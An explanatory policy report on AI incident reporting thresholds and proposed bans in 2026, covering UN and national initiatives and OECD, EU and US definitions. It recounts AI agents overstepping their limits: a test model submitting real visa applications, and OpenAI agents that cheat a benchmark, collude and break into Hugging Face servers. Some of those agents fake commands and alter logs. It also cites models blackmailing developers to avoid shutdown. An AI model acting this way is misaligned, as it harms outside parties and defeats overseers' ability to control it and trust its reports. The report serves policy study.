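# AI incident reporting thresholds and proposed bans on uncontrollable, untraceable or superintelligent AI

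## Who proposes reporting rules and bans on advanced AI

AI incident reporting rules require companies that build or run AI systems to notify an authority when certain events occur, while bans forbid anyone to build or use certain systems. In 2026, the UN's human rights chief, its Secretary-General, about thirty governments and several campaigns called for one or both. Some governments and companies have promised, in general terms, to share warnings about serious incidents, but no international agreement yet forbids any type of advanced AI.

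### The systems in question

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need something to measure, and they usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion). Developers can count operations fairly easily, but the count is a less certain guide to a model's abilities because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing.

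An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with a password and a network connection can act on its own bad answer without a person's help. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, a UN panel of scientists found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they already do not.

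An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. This matters for both reporting rules and bans because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers, as it could a model on its own servers, and may never learn what those copies do. Users can also remove the safeguards.

### How a report differs from a ban

Suppose that an AI agent, during a test, copies its own parameters to a server outside the company. The law might give the developer three days from discovery to tell a regulator. To check compliance, an inspector needs the dates of the discovery and the notice, and can look for both in the company's records. Once notified, the regulator can warn other developers and help track down the copy. This procedure does not prevent the first escape. It also depends heavily on the reporting threshold, the condition that triggers the duty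 to notify. If lawmakers set that threshold at deaths or large financial losses, the developer may lawfully keep quiet about the copying because it has not hurt anyone yet.

A ban has to work before the event, so its drafters must describe what is forbidden in advance. Even a clearly worded rule, such as "No one may train a model that is able to copy itself", would require an inspector to judge an ability that the model may never have shown, possibly during training. A mistaken ban also does more damage than an unnecessary report, because it takes away a harmless system and whatever good it would have done, rather than some hours of staff time. Supporters of bans accept this risk because they think some harms would be irreparable. They call a prohibition a red line when no benefit may outweigh it.

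The choice between reporting rules and bans depends partly on how much evidence policymakers want before they act. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it. A ban means acting before all the evidence is in. Reporting can provide some of it earlier, especially through reports of near misses, which are events where a safeguard or luck narrowly prevented serious harm.

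### What each body may do

Reporting rules and bans can be legally binding or voluntary. A binding law applies to everyone in a jurisdiction, and regulators and courts can punish those who break it. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only the states that join. It usually starts to affect companies once those states write it into their own law. Courts cannot enforce a voluntary pledge, but a company that breaks one risks its reputation and perhaps its access to ministers.

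Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission may fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act already bans certain uses of AI within the EU, such as social scoring. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states, has no comparable power. It publishes recommendations and definitions, including those of an AI incident and an AI hazard, and influences policy through the governments that adopt them.

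The UN General Assembly set up two further bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence and do not recommend policy. The Panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, contains findings that supporters of bans could cite, such as the lack of reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI, but the Panel leaves the decision on a ban to states.

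The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments talk to each other and to companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by calling for far-reaching worldwide controls, as Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The meeting's clearest achievement was attendance, since 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, by Guterres's count in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The meeting cannot have settled a common framework, because more than four months later Guterres was still asking states to begin talks on one.

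### The calls of autumn 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, can investigate, report and criticise, but he cannot make rules. In *HRC63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to unite "around agreed red lines". He called this a minimum, and also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He did not specify the red lines, but he described "too powerful" AI as AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers so that they will not turn it off.

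Both of Türk's examples have real precedents. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) matches the first to an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It matches the second to behaviour that several laboratories had reported in published evaluations. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents with agents during testing, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). Both examples are events, and a developer may not learn that its model can escape until it does, so as they stand they would serve better as reporting thresholds than as bans. A ban would have to specify which systems a company may not build, or what it must do with a system after the first escape.

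Campaigners have tried to fill that gap. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on prohibitions a year before Türk spoke. A declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, is more detailed. Its supporters want to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. They also want no one to design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

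Governments have signed milder texts. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a statement, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signers were 20 states and the president of the European Commission; neither the United States nor China was among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The signers want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states in this way would escalate a matter from one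 company or country to many, and the trigger would be an AI's capability rather than an accident. The signers call only for exploring the institution, not founding it, and they propose no ban.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the statement came out. Guterres warned the meeting against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

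#### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next round on 9 November, and this time companies also signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Four civil society organisations supported the declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the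 discussions.

The developers who signed commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also commit to build mechanisms that shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This shutdown commitment doesn't cover downloaded copies of open-weight models, which are outside their control. The developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards from such models but promise no specific remedy.

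The text is worded very cautiously on incidents. Signers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" as a general aim, but they only "recognize the value" of measures to achieve it: stronger reporting arrangements, a common way to classify incidents, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text contains no deadline and no list of reportable events, so a company could sign it and report nothing for a year without clearly breaking its word.

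Some of the passage is new, however. Signers want to share information about "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which means they see value in learning of problems before anyone is hurt. Governments also commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the first to know of a problem.

Small differences in wording between versions of the declaration suggest that verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, was under debate. In the Canadian version, leaders call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" as a fourth item, as does the Dutch text. Neither Canada nor France published a procedure for one state to check another. Developers accept outside evaluation of their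 models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The text supports that complaint, because it forbids no system and its promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards is only as strong as the standards that each national authority has set or recognised.

#### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November Barbados and the UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Tan (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses off the agenda.

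News reports differ on how much Guterres asked of states in his main request. In The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he asks them "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent and credible oversight. In allAfrica's account, he asks them only to "begin discussions" on one. The framework he proposed would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, had already told reporters, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," according to Global Issues. He said countries could use the document to build their own safety systems. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, before the proposed year is over.

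Guterres also argued for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that each country could learn from what had gone wrong elsewhere instead of meeting the same risks by itself, according to the paraphrase in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Including near misses goes beyond confirmed harm, much as the Paris signers did with their precursor signals. The reported remark doesn't specify who must report incidents or who would receive the reports.

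The second omission is a practical problem for much of the world. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could receive a warning about a dangerous AI agent and have nobody to act on it. This helps to explain why the summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is largely about money. In it, participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. They also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, went further in conversation. She said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency,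 and wanted to make it a condition of sale.

Guterres does want one outright ban, on autonomous weapons. He repeated his support for it in Bridgetown, and the next day he called at the Security Council for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For frontier models, he asked the same meeting for common baselines and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He may treat the two differently because the weapons are easier to describe. They choose whom to kill without a human decision. Nobody has yet offered governments an equally short and widely accepted description of a frontier model to be banned.

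### The United States and China

The UN Panel cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, and found that companies from the two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A rule on frontier models that left out both countries would therefore miss most of those models. The US federal government has preferred voluntary pledges. In September, American technology executives agreed with President Donald Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The AFP report in The Express Tribune describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two powers compete. That is a reasonable description of binding rules at the end of 2026, but it may be too pessimistic about talks, since the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts in Bridgetown.

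China made its own proposals before the autumn calls. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which the Chinese government calls for testing AI according to its level of risk. The government also wants developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to let others review, monitor and trace it, and it supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Control and traceability are thus already aims for developers in Chinese policy. A ban on systems that lack them would be much stricter, and it would have to fit with another principle of the 2023 initiative, that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

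## What counts as an AI incident, a hazard and a near miss

The Paris Call, signed by governments and companies, recognizes the value of a common way to classify AI incidents. The OECD had already published definitions in May 2024 that could serve as a basis for one. Those definitions depend heavily on whether anyone has been harmed, but some of the most informative events of 2026 harmed hardly anyone.

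### The OECD's definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

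The OECD calls an AI incident serious if it involves a death or harm of similar gravity, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society, possibly beyond that group's capacity to cope using its own resources.

In the OECD's terms, an AI hazard becomes an incident when it causes actual harm, and the categories above that differ only in how bad the harm is. Suppose a town uses an AI system to set the dose of chlorine in its drinking water. Engineers find that the system misreads one sensor, which is a hazard. One night the system orders ten times the right dose, and a technician notices and cancels the order. This is a near miss, but the OECD still counts it as a hazard because nobody drank the water. If the overdosed water reached the taps and people fell ill, that would be an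 incident. A death would make it a serious incident, and it might be a disaster if the town could not supply its hospitals without outside help.

A practical reason to draw the line at harm is that an inspector can usually establish whether people fell ill more easily than what might have happened to them. But the system made the same mistake on both nights, and engineers who want to repair it could learn as much from the first as from the second. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, therefore follow safety scientists in other industries and count near misses as incidents. They use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does, to mean a condition of the system, such as the misread sensor. They don't present their definition as ideal or ready for use in law, and as of July 2025 they found no consensus on what an AI incident is.

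### A common form that nobody has to file

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened and when, what harm followed and to whom, and what kind of AI system was involved. The OECD hopes policymakers will use the answers to identify high-risk systems and assess current and emerging risks. For example, if two towns in different countries had chlorine accidents after buying the same AI system, regulators could more easily notice the connection if both countries recorded the accidents in the same format.

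The framework's 29 criteria standardise the content of a report but don't require anyone to write one. Each country can adopt the format and fit its response to its own policies and laws.

Much of the public record of AI incidents currently comes from journalists. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the web for news reports and classifies them, so it misses incidents that companies keep secret. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) cites an OECD database in which incidents rose by almost 50% between April and October. Some of that rise may reflect growing press interest in AI. Volunteers also run databases to which anyone can submit an incident, but Wei and Heim point out that these often lack the technical detail engineers would need to prevent a recurrence.

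### The parts of a reporting threshold

A definition becomes a reporting threshold only when lawmakers attach a duty to it. A hypothetical rule might read, "A developer must notify the national AI regulator within 72 hours of learning that its agent has probably entered an outside computer system without permission, whatever the damage." This rule specifies who must report, to whom and by when. It also specifies the type of event (unauthorised entry), the severity (any) and how certain the developer must be that AI was a cause (probable).

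It is easy to overlook how certain a company must be that AI caused a harm before it has to report it. An agent's developer can often establish the cause from logs of what the agent did. This is harder when a person acts on the AI's output, as when a doctor follows a chatbot's bad advice and the patient dies. If the law requires proof that AI was the cause, the company can investigate for months before it has to report anything. If suspicion is enough, regulators will receive many reports of events in which AI was used but didn't contribute to the harm. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course for high-risk systems, where a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough, although its definition of a serious incident still requires harm.

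Deadlines raise a similar problem, because the law must say when they begin. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model under test sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Depending on the exact dates, a company in that position might meet a 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery, but it would miss one that runs from the event. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents unless the law also requires monitoring.

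Wei and Heim examine what a whole reporting system needs. They drew their framework of seven dimensions from the literature and from nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare.

| Dimension | What designers must decide | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the reports are for | Learning about safety; accountability for harm |
| Actors | Who submits reports and who receives them | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
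| Type of incident | What kind of problem to report | Safety, rights, security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How far events have moved towards harm | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether the law compels reporting | Voluntary, mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who can learn the reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does next | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

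A reporting system's policy goal constrains most of its other design choices. A regulator that wants engineers to report their mistakes voluntarily will get few reports if it fines those who do. Wei and Heim found that systems pursuing both learning and accountability are rare for this reason, and a government that wants both may need two separate systems.

They favour covering a wide range of actors because no single party sees everything. In aviation, at least ten other systems supplement the main one for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and by one estimate the authorities hear of 91% of collisions. A regulator that receives reports can punish, but it may also prefer not to hear about failures that would make it look bad. An agency without regulatory powers has less reason to ignore such failures and is more likely to be trusted.

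The type of incident determines how freely the recipient of a report can share it. Other developers need to know about safety hazards, which are ways an AI system could harm people, so they can avoid them. But publishing a security flaw, which leaves the system itself open to attack, may help attackers. Rights incidents, such as discrimination, need not involve an accident.

The dispute over harm reappears in the level of risk materialisation, which has one more stage than the OECD uses. A hazard becomes a "situation" when it comes into contact with the outside world. In the chlorine example, this happens when the town connects the faulty system to the real water supply.

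In a later version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2026) found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. Those mandates differ widely. China's rules for generative AI, for example, require companies to report illegal content, so a provider there may have to report a banned sentence even if it would not concern a safety engineer.

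Anonymity and post-reporting actions affect how candid reports are. An engineer may describe a colleague's error to an agency that removes the names and shares only the lesson, but stay silent if the same description could start an audit. The framework has no separate dimension for causal certainty or deadlines. Both matter more when reporting is mandatory, because a company then needs to know exactly when it has broken the law.

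### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case that is hard to classify. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, the model went to the website that normally hosts the real form and submitted that form there. *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), quotes this explanation from Anthropic.

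Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the agencies involved. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a State Department official said the model had submitted 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May, through a public form on the department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said that no agency systems had been compromised.

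In the OECD's terms this looks like a hazard, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, but the same behaviour could do harm. If a model completed the form with a real person's details and an officer refused the visa, that person might later have to explain a refusal they knew nothing about, because US visa forms ask about earlier refusals. The time that officials spent on the matter could be counted as harm, but then almost every computer error would be an incident.

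Whether it was also a near miss depends on the definition. If a near miss has to come close to serious harm, twenty incomplete forms are a weak example. Wei and Heim's looser definition requires only that an event could have caused harm, so under it the case would be a near miss and therefore an incident.

US officials have since produced a definition that fits the case better. A week after the disclosure, NIST, NSA and CISA, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and does not mean AI that outperforms all humans. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, seriously oversteps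 the limits that its operator set on the task or undermines human oversight. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. The agencies' examples include unauthorised interactions with external parties, and filing a visa application with the State Department fits that description. Hoefer also thinks that the case looks like a control incident.

The agencies also use "near miss" differently, to mean an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If a firewall had stopped Anthropic's model before it reached the live site, that could have been a control near miss. By the time the model had submitted the form, the event was already a control incident, although the applicants and the department were no worse off. A company could therefore report the same event to two authorities as a "near miss" when one of them counts it as an incident.

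The agencies exclude events that an outsider caused, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page that an agent reads (a prompt injection). They treat the agent as following instructions in such cases, even though its operator did not give them. Other official uses of "incident" are broader. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

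Under a rule that covered only actual harm, Anthropic would not have had to report the visa applications. A law with a broader definition could still miss the case if it covered only frontier models, because Anthropic described the model as an unreleased research model that was not at the frontier. Judging severity is also left largely to the company. Anthropic says that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", which seems right for the visa applications, but another company might say the same of something worse. In the federal guidance, the agencies leave a common severity score to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime.

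If the case stayed private, other developers would also miss a specific and simple lesson, which is to make sure that an agent given a practice form cannot reach the real one. The agencies recommend this kind of precaution when they advise companies to restrict agents, where possible, to an approved list of network addresses. An early report might have helped Anthropic too, since 19 of the 20 applications came three months after the first. But a duty to report would not have been enough, because, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic found its cases through a review that began only in July.

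The White House told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm, although there was no agreed definition of an incident. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the order in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. Officials described reporting as a national security obligation, but their statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. The administration then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Until he produces one, companies that want to comply have to guess which events count.

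### Harm without an event

The visa case has dates and a count of forms, but some harms have neither. For example, a chatbot with 100 million users could slightly worsen people's sleep and isolate them a little from their friends. If this raised the share of users who become depressed in a given year from 8.0% to 8.1%, there would be 100,000 additional cases, far more than any accident discussed so far would cause. Yet there may be no conversation that anyone could identify as the moment when something went wrong.

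Each part of a reporting threshold fails in this case. No single event triggers the reporting deadline, and each conversation looks harmless, so none reaches the required severity. Even when a user becomes depressed, nobody can say that the chatbot was the cause, because about 80 in every 81 depressed users would have become depressed anyway. The link between the AI and the harm appears only in comparisons of large groups, and the company may be the only party with the data to make them.

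Under the OECD's wording, a "circumstance" or a "series of events" can be an incident, so a regulator could fairly call the chatbot's effect an AI incident. But the company would still need to know when a slow change in its users' health had become reportable. The American definition of a control incident doesn't help either, because the chatbot may be doing what its operator intended.

Pesticides are a better model for AI incident reporting than plane crashes, because they can harm many people a little, often far from where they were used, and no single party sees the whole pattern. Wei and Heim describe how farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, hospitals and state governments in the United States all report to a large network of systems. They suggest that AI may need similarly broad coverage, and mention psychological manipulation and harm to mental health among the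 effects that traditional safety science did not anticipate.

For the invented chatbot, lawmakers could require the company to measure certain outcomes every few months and to report when the rate across a population, rather than a single event, passes a set level. This would be expensive, and people would argue over which outcomes to measure and what to compare them with. A small rise, such as 0.1 percentage points, would also be hard to tell from chance or from other changes in users' lives without a very large and careful study. Regular measurement might still find the harm, which a form that begins with the date of the incident is very unlikely to do.

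### Too many reports and too many lawsuits

A broader definition brings in more reports. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and overstep their instructions in one out of 10,000, a rule that covered every such action would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. Most would concern minor events, and a regulator with a small staff could miss an important one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect unnecessary information. He would rather focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. He also warned that reporting could lead to litigation.

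The second worry is more serious because it affects how honest the reports are. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Company lawyers will therefore prefer short, vague reports, or none at all if the law allows it.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argues that a well-designed reporting system lowers the risk of litigation. In court, companies must show that they acted reasonably, and a company that reported its incidents, learned from others' and made improvements has written evidence of this. The argument works for careful companies, but if a company reported the same fault three times and didn't repair it, its reports would help to prove negligence.

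American aviation has long used confidential or no-blame reporting. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary reporting system. It guarantees anonymity, and people who report receive some protection from liability. Wei and Heim regard this as the gold standard for voluntary systems not run by a regulator. A similar system for AI would remove much of the legal reason not to report.

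It is less clear how a no-blame system would affect the number of reports. Companies that fear punishment for omitting something may report everything, and a no-blame system gives them less reason to do so. But it also makes reporting safer, which should encourage more reports. The regulator's workload would fall mainly through a division of work, in which a separate body sorts the minor cases and passes on the patterns. Jeanmarie proposes a division of this kind. She would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and leave near misses and operational failures to voluntary reporting.

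Confidentiality may keep people harmed by an AI system from ever learning why. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only the report, so that plaintiffs could not use it in court but could still demand the logs and emails behind it. Jeanmarie's division has a different weakness, which is that the visa applications would fall on the voluntary side, where the government would hear of them only if the company were as willing to disclose them as Anthropic was.

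## Thresholds that require harm, tested on the AI breaches of 2026

The twenty visa applications were little more than a nuisance. A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took nine days to find out. The breach injured nobody, and most of the reporting laws in force apply only after an injury or similarly grave harm. Few people would deny that regulators needed to hear of the breach, so it is a useful test of those laws.

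### The rules in force

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two reporting duties in the Act use this definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

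Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products) in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may file an incomplete report first, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The European Commission announced that these rules would apply from August 2026.

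Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, so it is the provision that applies to OpenAI. Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two, five, ten or fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. The five-day deadline is for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

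California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
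3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

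New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both use essentially the same definition as California but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

Besides its content rules for generative AI, China has general rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required network operators to report any incident that reaches the second-lowest of four severity grades. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The cause does not matter, so an attack by an AI agent counts the same as one by a human hacker.

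| Rule | Trigger | Severity | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | One of the Act's four results; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; in the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | One of the Act's four results | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority |
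| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, except for deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
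| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Incident that harms a network, its data or its services | Second-lowest of four grades, or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Police and the sector's regulator for critical infrastructure; otherwise the provincial cyberspace authority |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses on its public products to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although the agents were supposed to work alone. On 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not realise that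 the agents were cooperating.

OpenAI had another chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the staff on call decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the internal service that held the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

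In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the breach. Stuck agents began to look for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July, one took control of part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The next day, another found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

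The agents reached 41 production servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). They then went further into OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

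None of this improved the agents' test results. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to reject answers not found in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found.

#### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the models reason before acting.

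One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the tests, for roughly 5%. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, although every case the investigators saw was an obvious trial of the technique. Agents also altered some activity logs, but not the ones the transcripts came from. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

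Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, and describes others that acted to stop the transfer of private data. Regulators would want to know about this variation too, because it could help them judge whether the developer can train the behaviour away.

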